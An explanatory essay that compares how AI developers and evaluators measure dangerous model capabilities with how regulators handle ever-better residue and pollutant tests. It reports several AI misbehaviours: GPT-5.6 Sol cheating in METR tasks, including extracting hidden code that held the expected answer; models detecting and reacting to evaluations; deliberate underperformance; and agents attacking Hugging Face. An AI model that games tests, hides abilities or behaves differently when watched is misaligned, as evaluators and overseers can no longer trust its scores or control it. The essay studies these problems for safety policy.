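AISI held the budget at 10 million tokens to isolate the effect of newer models. GPT-4o (released August 2024) completed an average of 1.7 of the 32 steps in The Last Ones, and Claude Opus 4.6 (released February 2026) completed an average of 9.8. Raising the budget to 100 million tokens produced further gains of up to 59%.

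A model can change while keeping the same name. AISI tested two versions of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. In 3 of 10 attempts, the newer version completed a simulated attack that no model had finished before.

Newer models also tend to benefit more from a large budget, so the measured improvement from one model to the next depends partly on the budget. A budget that was more than enough for an old model may be too small to show much of what its successor can do.

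METR, a research non-profit, publishes time horizons for AI models, meaning the length of software task, measured by how long it takes people, that a model has a 50% chance of completing. Most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). These became too easy for newer models, so METR added longer tasks in Time Horizon 1.1. It also removed flawed tasks, as the LessWrong post *METR Time Horizons* reports, and its estimate of the pace of progress rose. Changing the tasks can cause part of such a rise, even if the models stay the same.

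METR extended the tasks again in November 2026 (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some of the new tasks test judgment. One asked models to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. Scores that include such tasks measure more than coding, so comparing them directly with older scores would be misleading.

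The scoring rule made an even larger difference when METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol that June. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same type of harness. METR defined cheating as exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy the task disallowed. In one case, Sol extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer.

| How METR treated cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
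|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Not stated |

All three estimates come from the same attempts by the same model. The usual rule, which counts an attempt as a failure if the model cheated, may underestimate the model because it might have succeeded honestly. Counting the attempt as a success credits the model with an ability it did not show. Discarding these attempts left no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

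METR considered none of the estimates robust. It instead used other test scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend to judge that Sol was not far ahead of the best existing models. That judgment is reasonable but much less direct than a measurement, and some of the evidence came from the company whose model METR was testing.

Scoring can also overstate ability without any cheating. McFadyen and colleagues let a model submit up to 999 answers in one attempt and counted the attempt as a success if any answer was correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated answers added 25.2 points when the model was told whether each one was right, and 9.3 when it was not. A user who doesn't know the answer can't provide that feedback, but a hacker often can, because it is usually obvious whether a break-in has worked. The score with feedback may therefore be the right one for cyber attacks.

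### When a model recognises the test

An AI model may behave differently if it detects that it is being tested, unlike a urine sample, which contains the same amount of clenbuterol whichever laboratory tests it. Researchers call a model's ability to detect tests evaluation awareness.

The resulting error can go in either direction, according to *EvalDetectBench* (2026), a set of tests for this awareness. A model might behave well because it detects an evaluation, or badly because it detects that its actions are simulated and will have no consequences. If a model held back on a dangerous task, its score would understate its ability even if it had a large budget and excellent tools. A more elaborate evaluation might make this worse if the extra detail gave the model more clues that it was being tested.

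Measurements of evaluation awareness are still hard to compare, because developers use different methods. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of each of six models to distinguish test prompts from prompts typical of ordinary use. At the layer where the classifier worked best, its AUROC was above 0.7 for all six models, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. This means that, given one prompt of each kind, the classifier would rank the test prompt as more test-like over 70% of the time.

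This shows that the models' internal activity differs between the two kinds of prompt, but not that 70% of evaluations are wrong or that the models changed their behaviour. The classifier may also have detected differences in wording that have little to do with recognising a test.

METR saw more direct signs in GPT-5.6 Sol, which reasoned about the evaluation environment during the tests. Sol also cheated fairly openly, and METR was somewhat reassured that this was easy to detect. METR would worry more about a later model that showed far fewer such signs, because it might have learned to evade detection.

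## How AI developers' thresholds specify the test

Several AI developers have published policies, usually called frontier safety frameworks, that tie their safeguards to the results of such tests. Under these policies, a developer will put stated safeguards in place if a model reaches a stated level of ability. Anthropic (2026), which makes the Claude models, wrote its first policy in September 2023 and reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar ones within months.

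In 2024, one of Anthropic's thresholds was a model's ability to significantly help someone with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. A model that reached this threshold needed AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards, which include filters against misuse and stronger protection for the model's weights, the numbers a thief could use to run a copy of it.

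The phrase "significantly help" in an AI developer's threshold has no unit of measurement, unlike a residue limit, which is set in units such as parts per billion. Testers have to choose tasks that would reveal whether a model can help that much and decide how hard to try to draw that ability out.

### What each document asks of testers

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) had two triggers for a full assessment. One was a fourfold rise in "effective compute", meaning an improvement equal to what four times the training computation would have produced. The other was six months of accumulated improvements in fine-tuning and other elicitation methods. Under this second trigger, even a model that nobody had altered could need retesting, because people had learned to get more out of it. Anthropic counted months because it had no way to measure how much the improvements added. The count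 was crude, since a month with a major new technique counted the same as a month with none.

In the assessment, Anthropic had to show that researchers with a realistic attacker's resources could not get sufficiently useful results from the model. Anthropic had to test versions without safety training, because an attacker might bypass it or steal the weights. It also had to consider what scaffolding, fine-tuning and expert prompting could add, and informally forecast how much better the model would do by the next round. The model passed if it was unlikely to reach a threshold without "surprising advances in widely accessible post-training enhancements".

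Anthropic's own testing had fallen short of this. In its log of changes to the policy, Anthropic (2026) acknowledges that some tests in the first year lacked basic techniques, such as asking the model to reason step by step or taking the best of several answers. It called the risk of substantial under-elicitation low. An employee who had worked on the policy went further in a comment on the LessWrong post *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, writing that there had been "significant under-elicitation" but that the models were so far from the thresholds that better elicitation was unlikely to take them across. That is a fair defence of weak tests when models are far from a threshold, but it no longer holds as they approach one.

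Anthropic's 2023 policy required testing every three months. The company finished one round three days late because its teams were still refining their elicitation. It then relaxed the interval to six months to avoid rushed work.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026 and dropped both triggers. Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report covering all its public models every three to six months, and a shorter discussion when it releases a significantly more capable model. The policy does not prescribe an elicitation method. It recommends that every developer whose model reaches a threshold make "a strong argument" that catastrophe is unlikely, but Anthropic says it cannot commit to following all the policy's recommendations unless other developers do.

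The first version of Anthropic's policy was much more specific, and called for testers to spend 1% of compute on elicitation and leave a sixfold buffer below the threshold. Anthropic removed those figures in 2024 because particular methods go out of date and nobody could say with confidence how large the buffer should be. With a policy based on arguments, Anthropic can adopt a new technique without an amendment. But outsiders will find it much harder to agree on whether an argument is strong than it was to check whether Anthropic had tested on time. Anthropic concedes that developers may differ widely on the strength of an argument.

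OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines two capability levels. A "High" capability significantly increases an existing route to severe harm, and a "Critical" one creates a new kind of threat. Testers try to approximate everything an adversary could extract from the model by using its most powerful settings, a version that almost never refuses, and the best scaffolds then available. If OpenAI plans to release the weights, testers should also fine-tune the model. If a model deliberately underperforms in tests, OpenAI must find a way to overcome this or assume a cautious upper estimate of its ability.

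OpenAI treats any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on a model's capabilities and promises to watch for new techniques and reassess "as needed", with no fixed interval. The LessWrong post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that the purpose of these evaluations is to find an upper bound. The objection is sound, because a developer that relies on a model's failure to show a capability in a test also needs a margin for what the test missed.

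The first version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, resembled Anthropic's. The company aimed to test models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. It also tried to give the models the kind of scaffolding that users would probably build later.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, asks for at least state-of-the-art elicitation. A test that satisfied the code one year may therefore fall short the next. In May 2026 OpenAI published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), on how its practices fit the code and a Californian law. According to this document, the two frameworks may define catastrophic risk differently, so one model may have to meet two sets of definitions.

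### Claude Opus 4 and the tests that stopped helping

Under its 2024 policy, Anthropic had to treat a model as having crossed a threshold unless it could show that the model was far enough below it. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* in force in May 2025 kept this rule. Anthropic could release a model if it was sufficiently far from the thresholds, or if it had ASL-3 safeguards and a follow-up check had confirmed that it did not need stronger ones.

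That month Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards. The company could no longer rule out that the model could help a novice build a weapon, though it had not established that the model could do so.

Nine months later the question was still open. Anthropic explained that its models now passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly, so it could not argue that the risk was low. But passing such tests does not show that someone could make a pathogen in a laboratory, so it could not argue that the risk was high either, a position it calls the "zone of ambiguity". It had supported an extensive laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended.

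This differs from a chemist's problem near the detection limit, where a better instrument can usually show whether a sample contains 0.1 ppb of a drug. Anthropic's quick tests were sensitive enough to detect the models' knowledge, but they measured something only loosely connected to the harm, much as FDA's test for carbadox measured the wrong compound.

### OpenAI's 27 days with Astra

OpenAI made a similar precautionary decision in February 2026 to treat GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity. The decision about GPT-6 Astra that summer had larger consequences.

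A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of all severity levels in many well-protected, critical systems without human help. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets when given only the goal. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical. It had reached that conclusion the night before, based on a few days of internal tests and expert opinions.

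OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls, and began monitoring every use of the model with tools. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), monitoring took roughly a fifth as much computing power as the activity being monitored, and many Astra projects were still on hold on 18 August. OpenAI had also halted some training of its latest models for two weeks, partly because of a separate incident in which its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face.

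On 1 September, after more tests, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that the model was Critical, the first to reach that level. OpenAI released it with stronger protections two days later, 27 days after the "cannot rule out" assessment (OpenAI, *Safety overview*, 2026).

By OpenAI's own account, then, the precaution was justified, but it can also disrupt users' legitimate work. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), OpenAI warned that the safeguards may mistake such work for misuse, even when it is unrelated to security. In ChatGPT, a user may have to review the flagged action, but if a program is using Astra through OpenAI's developer interface, its task will stop.

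It is harder to say whether OpenAI kept to its framework. For a Critical capability, the 2025 text requires the company to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI also expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. But on 18 August, with Astra already provisionally Critical, it was still rewriting the document, as Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported. Some training and testing of Astra continued under the new controls. OpenAI complied if those controls amounted to the required specification, but outsiders had no published Critical standard to compare them with.

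### Who has to prove what

FDA refuses to approve a carcinogenic animal drug if its maker cannot supply an adequate test for residues. Similarly, under Anthropic's 2024 rule, a company that could not show that a model was safe enough had to treat it as dangerous. Both rules put the burden of proof on the company, which removes an incentive to test badly.

FDA and Anthropic are also alike in basing the test's required sensitivity on the hazard. FDA works it out from the cancer risk, and Anthropic worked it out from what a realistic attacker could do. OpenAI's "best presently-available scaffolds" and the EU's "state-of-the-art" elicitation instead refer to the best method available at the time.

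The developers did not take any of this from food law. Anthropic credits the research group METR and government proposals for the design of its policy, and the comparison with FDA is an analogy from outside the field. The analogy fails on consequences. FDA cannot lawfully approve a drug without an adequate test, while Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI released Astra, both with added safeguards. Congress wrote FDA's rule, and FDA is independent of the companies it regulates. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the company has met its own standard. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations that the company's leaders can reject.

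However, a legal ban sometimes takes longer to protect people than a developer's threshold does. Carbadox apparently stayed on sale for nearly three years after the FDA revoked its only approved test, whereas Claude Opus 4 had its extra safeguards from the day it was released.

### When better testing creates the hazard

Better elicitation can increase the risk being tested for, whereas a chemist who learns to detect a tenth as much DES doesn't add any to anyone's liver. The techniques that testers use are often available to everyone else. If someone publishes a better harness for hacking, for example, testers find more ability and hackers get more help. Attackers can also pay for the larger computing budgets that improved results in AISI's cyber tests.

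A model that crosses a threshold because of a new public technique has become more dangerous. The usual complaint against zero tolerance, that the rule becomes stricter while the danger stays the same, is therefore much weaker for AI.

The complaint still applies to techniques that outsiders cannot use. A developer's testers might raise a model's score by fine-tuning its weights on confidential data. If the weights are secure and customers cannot fine-tune the model, the score may be a poor guide to what customers could do. Anthropic addressed this with the phrase "widely accessible", which limited the test to techniques that a moderately resourced group could use. But the company still had to allow for theft of the weights, so it could not ignore fine-tuning altogether.

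### Thresholds well above zero

Most AI thresholds also differ from zero tolerance by allowing limited amounts of the capabilities they cover. OpenAI, for example, defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model that can provide basic information about viruses or find a simple software bug does not exceed such a threshold. In this respect, the thresholds are more like the numerical pesticide tolerances that replaced "no residue" in 1966.

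Those tolerances work because an old test and a new one should roughly agree on amounts well above the detection limit. But different elicitation methods can produce different scores anywhere on the scale, as Astra's two sets of ARC-AGI-3 results showed. The result can therefore depend on the test even when the threshold is well above zero.

Acting "as though" a model has crossed the threshold also brings back some of the strictness of zero tolerance. The safeguards then apply whenever the developer can't rule out that the model has crossed, even if its true ability is still below the threshold. That seems reasonable when the harm could be thousands of deaths and the remedy is a filter. It would be much harder to justify if the remedy were to stop all development.

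### Models already released

Laboratories retested urine from the London Olympics to find out what athletes had taken years earlier. A developer that retests an old model learns about a danger that may still exist, because people are still using the model, perhaps with newer tools.

A developer that runs the model on its own computers can restrict or withdraw it. Under its 2024 policy, Anthropic would first try interim measures, such as blocking some answers or switching to a weaker model for certain subjects. If these were not enough, it would withdraw the model and replace it with one below the threshold.

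Nobody can do this with open weights, which anyone may download, copy and modify. Anthropic noted in its policy that a model with public weights might be unable to pass the ASL-3 safeguard tests, because fine-tuning can probably remove the safeguards easily. Contaminated meat can be recalled only until someone eats it, but its residue does not become more potent in storage, whereas downloaded weights can become more useful to an attacker each time elicitation improves.

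A developer deciding whether to release a model's weights therefore has to account for techniques that do not exist yet. OpenAI's rule that testers should fine-tune such a model covers only today's methods. Developers can only forecast later ones, and Anthropic admitted in 2024 that its own such forecasts were informal and very difficult to make.

### Changing the threshold instead

A developer whose model approaches a threshold can add safeguards, as Anthropic and OpenAI did in the cases above. It can also rewrite the threshold. Both companies have done this and published their reasons. Anthropic's May 2026 change appears in version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

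| Change | Before | After | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024 | A model that could copy itself and adapt without help triggered stronger safeguards | The same ability triggers further testing | At the level first chosen, the ability did not need ASL-3 |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | The framework covered persuasion | Other policies cover it | Persuasion did not fit the framework's definition of severe harm |
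| Anthropic, May 2026 | Significant help for threat actors, such as expert-backed teams, in making weapons far worse than COVID-19 | Replacing a scarce world-leading specialist in making weapons at least comparable to COVID-19 | To track the threat more closely |

Rewriting a threshold doesn't necessarily loosen it. In May 2026 Anthropic raised the ability required to meet its threshold, from helping a team to replacing a kind of specialist who may number only in the hundreds, but it also lowered the scale of disaster that counts.

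Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research changed more often. In 2024 it covered a model that could do all the work of an entry-level researcher at the company, or dramatically speed up progress. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the entry-level threshold, but that ruling this out was becoming harder, and was more subjective than it would like. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of its policy set the threshold instead at a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one.

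Readers were unsure what this meant, so Anthropic clarified in April that it was referring to the progress of AI as a whole, not researchers' productivity. By July the policy included an example in which computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each normally improve threefold in a year, for a combined ninefold gain. Doubling that rate means fitting two such years into one, for an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). Under the July text, Anthropic would also consider the threshold met if its models could replace its whole research staff at up to about five times the cost.

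The July revision also excludes one case from the threshold. If progress would have halved without AI's help, and AI keeps it at its old rate, then AI has doubled progress compared with what would have happened, but Anthropic does not count this as crossing the threshold. It wants to identify the start of runaway self-improvement, and in this case progress may just continue at the same pace. The distinction is sensible for that purpose, but it makes the threshold harder to reach and harder to test, since nobody can observe how fast progress would have been without AI.

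The timing looks suspicious, because Anthropic replaced a threshold just as it was struggling to show that its models fell below it. In its defence, the company disclosed the difficulty. It published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 even though it had concluded that its policy did not yet require one, and for biology it had added the safeguards first. It also openly gave its reasons for version 3.0: pre-set thresholds had turned out more ambiguous than it expected, governments had been slow to act, and one company could hardly meet some of the higher requirements alone.

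The first of those reasons concerns measurement, and better tests might remove it. The last concerns the disadvantages of keeping the promise. A change for that reason may still be wise if, as Anthropic argues, pausing alone would let less careful rivals lead the field, but it isn't evidence that the models are safer than the old threshold implied. The 2024 change to the threshold for self-copying is easier to defend because Anthropic had concluded that the ability was less dangerous than it first thought.

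If a rival releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may also lower its own without changing the threshold. It must first find that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change, and stay more protective than the rival.

When FDA changed its definition of "no residue", it had to publish a proposal and invite comments. Anthropic's board can approve a new threshold after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company. Anthropic then has to publish the new text by the day it takes effect and list what changed.

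## Fixing the test or using the best one available

An AI developer can choose its own test and rewrite its own threshold. Legislators and agencies usually have less freedom, and they have dealt with improving measurement in five main ways:

- They name one test and go by its result, however old the test gets.
- They require the best test available at the time of the decision.
- They set a numerical limit and accept any test sensitive enough to check it.
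- They set the limit at what laboratories can measure today and review it on a schedule.
- They switch to a new test and convert the limit so that it stays as strict as before.

### One residue under five rules

Suppose a food always contains 0.5 ppb of a chemical that does harm only above 1 ppb. Over twenty years, the best detection limit falls by about 14% a year, from 2 ppb to 0.1 ppb. It reaches 1 ppb after four and a half years and 0.5 ppb after just over nine. A second food contains a harmful 1.5 ppb, which chemists can detect after about two years.

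| Rule | Food with 0.5 ppb (harmless) | Food with 1.5 ppb (harmful) |
|---|---|---|
| The original test, permanently | Always legal | Always legal |
| The best test available | Violation after 9 years | Violation after 2 years |
| A limit of 1 ppb and any adequate test | Always legal | Illegal from the start, provable after 2 years |
| A limit equal to the detection limit, reviewed every 5 years | Violation after 10 years | Violation after 5 years |
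| A new test and a converted limit | Always legal | Always legal |

In the fourth row, reviews lower the limit from 2 ppb to 0.95 in year 5 and to 0.45 in year 10. The last row also starts with a limit of 2 ppb. If the new test also detects a breakdown product and gives results 50% higher, the converted limit is 3 ppb. The new test then measures the two foods at 0.75 and 2.25 ppb, so both are still legal.

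After twenty years, only the 1 ppb limit still distinguishes the harmless food from the harmful one. But setting that limit requires knowing that harm begins at 1 ppb, and nobody knew where harm began for DES or chloramphenicol.

### Mercury in wastewater

In the United States, a factory or sewage works needs a permit to discharge waste into a river or lake, and the permit may limit the mercury in it. For years dischargers could generally choose among several tests that EPA had approved. Hanlon (2007), in *Analytical Methods for Mercury in National Pollutant Discharge Elimination System (NPDES) Permits*, a memo to EPA's regional offices, compared them:

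| Test | Approved | Lowest level it can measure |
|---|---|---|
| Methods 245.1 and 245.2 | 1974 | 200 ppt |
| Method 1631E | 2002 | 0.5 ppt |
| Method 245.7 | 2007 | 5 ppt |

Most states wanted to keep mercury in their waters below levels that ranged from 1 to 50 ppt. For the Great Lakes, the level set to protect human health was 1.8 ppt. A plant discharging 150 ppt, more than 80 times the Great Lakes level, could use a 1974 test and truthfully report that it had detected no mercury.

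Regulators set the Great Lakes mercury limits before laboratories could measure such small amounts, according to *An Evaluation of Low-Level Mercury Analytical Techniques*. Method 1631, the test that carmakers and electric utilities sued EPA over, made it possible to check compliance with them.

EPA's *National Pollutant Discharge Elimination System (NPDES)* (2014) required "sufficiently sensitive" tests for all pollutants. A test qualifies if it can measure down to the limit. For a permit application, a less sensitive test also qualifies if the discharge contains enough of the pollutant for the test to measure. If no approved test can measure down to the limit, the discharger must use the most sensitive approved test.

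Suppose the limit is 2 ppt and a plant uses Method 245.7. A reading of 7 ppt is acceptable evidence for its application. But if the test finds nothing, the true level could still be between 2 and 5 ppt, so the plant has to use the more sensitive Method 1631E. If the limit is 12 ppt, Method 245.7 is sufficient.

EPA made an exception for permits that say "no detect" instead of giving a number. If the treatment on which the requirement is based might leave traces that only the new test can measure, officials may keep judging the plant by the old test, so that a better instrument doesn't make an achievable requirement impossible to meet. If the treatment removes the pollutant completely, the plant must use the new test.

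EPA acknowledged that some plants might have to install more treatment even though their limits had not changed. It did not estimate the cost because, when it writes a rule, it assumes that everyone already complies with existing ones. The legal reasoning is sound, since a plant discharging 150 ppt under a 12 ppt limit was in violation all along. But EPA had approved the test that failed to reveal this, so the plant's managers had some excuse. The 2014 rule gave them time by leaving existing permits unchanged until officials renewed or modified them.

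Commenters also pointed out that the most sensitive test is not always the best. Gas chromatography alone may detect smaller amounts of a pollutant than gas chromatography with mass spectrometry, but the combined method identifies the pollutant more reliably. Industry complained that Method 1631 required cleaner sampling than many factories could manage. One commenter objected to the suggested use of laboratory air filters soaked in gold chloride to trap stray mercury. EPA said the filters were optional and allowed a less sensitive test where a plant could document that clean sampling was impossible.

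### Counting asbestos fibres

Asbestos standards limit the number of fibres in a given volume of air, so the measured count depends on which fibres the microscope can show. The usual light microscope shows fibres down to about 0.2 micrometres wide and cannot distinguish asbestos from other fibres. A transmission electron microscope can identify asbestos and shows fibres less than a tenth as wide.

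There is still a good argument for using the weaker instrument. *Differential Counting of Asbestos Using Phase Contrast and Fluorescence Microscopy* points out that exposure limits come from health studies in which researchers counted fibres with light microscopes. The workers in those studies also breathed thin fibres that nobody counted. If an electron microscope shows three times as many fibres in the same air, the air is no more dangerous. A limit based on the old counts therefore requires either the old microscope or a reliable way to convert the new counts.

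*European harmonization of asbestos exposure assessment* (Franken, Tromp and colleagues, 2025) looked for a factor to convert between light-microscope and electron-microscope counts. The 27 studies it found that compared microscopes directly gave factors from 0.3 to 140. For fibres of the standard size, the transmission electron microscope gave 2.8 times the light-microscope count on average. When analysts also counted thin and short fibres, it gave about 42 times the light-microscope count.

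A statistical model of about 40,000 workplace measurements estimated the conversion factor at 10.7. But more than 39,000 of the measurements came from France, and only 219 were made with a light microscope, so this estimate may partly reflect differences between worksites. The model also associated exhaust ventilation with more asbestos in the air, which suggests that it did not separate the effects properly. Franken and colleagues concluded that no general conversion was possible.

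The EU tightened its asbestos limit instead of trying to keep it equally strict. *Directive (EU) 2023/2668 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023) gave member states until 21 December 2025 to cut the limit from 100,000 fibres per cubic metre of air to 10,000, which a light microscope can still measure. From 21 December 2029, laboratories must use electron microscopy or a method at least as accurate. Each country must then apply a limit of 10,000 that includes fibres thinner than 0.2 micrometres, a limit of 2,000 that excludes them, or both.

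Air with 5,000 thicker fibres and 3,000 thin ones per cubic metre would be legal under the 10,000 limit, which counts both, but would have two and a half times the fibres allowed under the 2,000 limit, which counts only the thicker ones. The two limits are equally strict only if thin fibres make up 80% of the total. Franken and colleagues estimated the share at 30% to 45% for two common types of asbestos and 5% to 10% for a third, so the 2,000 limit is probably stricter.

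The EU had a strong reason to tighten the limit, because asbestos accounts for up to 78% of the occupational cancers that member states recognise. By the end of 2028, the European Commission must review whether the limits can go lower and how the new counting methods relate to them.

### A converted limit for cars

The EU converted its CO2 limit for cars to suit a new test. The limit had been an average of 95 grams per kilometre for new cars, measured in a laboratory test called the New European Driving Cycle (NEDC). Cars emitted more on real roads, and the growing gap eroded the benefits of the limits, according to a recital in EU law published by the legal database Lexaris. The EU therefore adopted a more realistic test, the Worldwide harmonised Light Vehicles Test Procedure (WLTP), which generally gives higher figures.

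At first, officials converted WLTP results back into NEDC figures so that the limit would stay equally strict, as Transport & Environment's *Carmakers’ hands tied as EU agrees CO2 targets will be based on new test* explains. From 1 January 2021, the regulation, as consolidated by the European Union (2025), measures emissions on WLTP alone. To set each manufacturer's new target, officials used the results of its 2020 cars on both tests:

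New target = WLTP average × (old target ÷ NEDC average)

In this invented example, two manufacturers both have an old target of 95:

| Grams of CO2 per kilometre | Manufacturer A | Manufacturer B |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 average on NEDC | 100 | 100 |
| 2020 average on WLTP | 115 | 130 |
| New target | 109.3 | 123.5 |

Each manufacturer still has to cut its emissions by 5%, but B gets a looser target because the old test, NEDC, understated its emissions more. If B had designed its cars to do well on NEDC, the conversion would preserve that advantage.

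Manufacturers could also gain by reporting high WLTP figures in 2020. If A had declared 122 instead of 115, its target would have been 115.9, and its cars could have met that target without any changes. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) analysed such over-declaration. The EU used measured emissions to calculate the 2021 baseline for later cuts, starting with 15% from 2025.

Conversion also took time. In September 2022, nearly nine months after 2021 had ended, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2022/2087* specified which values manufacturers were to use for their 2021 to 2024 targets.

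The conversion was possible because manufacturers had results from both tests for the same cars. AI testers can also run two methods on one model, but the results may not yield a usable conversion factor. GPT-6 Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score was 1.6 to 5.6 times as high on the Provider Adapter harness as on the Standard one, depending on how much the model reasoned.

### What each choice costs

A fixed test lets people find out in advance whether they comply. An exporter can send a sample to a laboratory that uses the official method and expect about the same result an inspector would get. A fixed test also makes comparisons fair, which is why the UK AI Security Institute still uses its old token cap to track progress.

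The main drawback of a fixed test is the harm it cannot detect, such as harm from the carcinogenic residues that FDA's carbadox test did not measure. A fixed test also gives people an incentive to do well on the test instead of reducing the harm, and the 1995 Justice Department opinion allows drug companies to submit a test that barely qualifies.

Requiring the best available test makes it harder to hide harm. New steroid tests, for example, exposed most of the London 2012 dopers. But if some laboratories are better than others, the outcome also depends on which one tests the sample, as it did for Alberto Contador. And people can't use a test that doesn't exist yet to check in advance whether they comply.

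Some regulators reduce these drawbacks by using sensitive tests to start investigations and a fixed limit to decide on penalties, as the EU does for banned drugs in imports. This is usually the fairest use of a very sensitive test, but only if investigators can find other evidence, such as a farm's drug supplies or an athlete's earlier samples.

### The earlier cases compared

The fourth column shows whether the number comes from an estimate of harm or from something else, such as what laboratories can measure.

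| Rule | Who chooses the test | What triggers a change | Does the number rest on risk? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US pesticides without a tolerance | Enforcement laboratories | A better test | No number |
| US pesticide tolerances | Company supplies it, agency accepts it | An amended tolerance | Yes |
| EU default pesticide limit | Official laboratories | An amendment | No |
| DES in livestock, until 1979 | FDA | FDA approving or revoking a test | No, it came from the mouse test |
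| Carcinogenic animal drugs since 2002 | Company proposes it, FDA approves it | FDA changing the approved test | Partly, as risk sets the minimum sensitivity |
| Carcinogenic dyes and food additives | FDA judges the animal studies | A finding of cancer in animals | No number |
| US packaging threshold | FDA | An amendment | Yes |
| US drinking water | EPA | A new regulation, with a review every six years | Only where the health goal is above zero and measurable |
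| Banned drugs in EU imports | Official laboratories that meet a minimum standard | An amendment, with regular reviews | Mostly no |
| Unapproved GM crops in EU feed | EU reference laboratory | An amendment | No |
| Most doping substances | Accredited laboratories | A better test, even on stored urine | No number |
| Clenbuterol in athletes | Accredited laboratories | WADA changing the level | No, it allows for contaminated meat |
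| Driving with any trace of THC | Forensic laboratories | A better test | No number |
| THC limit in England and Wales | Forensic laboratories | An amendment | No, it excludes accidental exposure |
| German THC limit | Forensic laboratories | An amendment | Yes, approximately |
| Anthropic's 2024 policy | Anthropic | More effective compute, or six months of better elicitation | Yes, but in words |
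| OpenAI's 2025 framework | OpenAI | New techniques, "as needed" | Yes, mostly in words |
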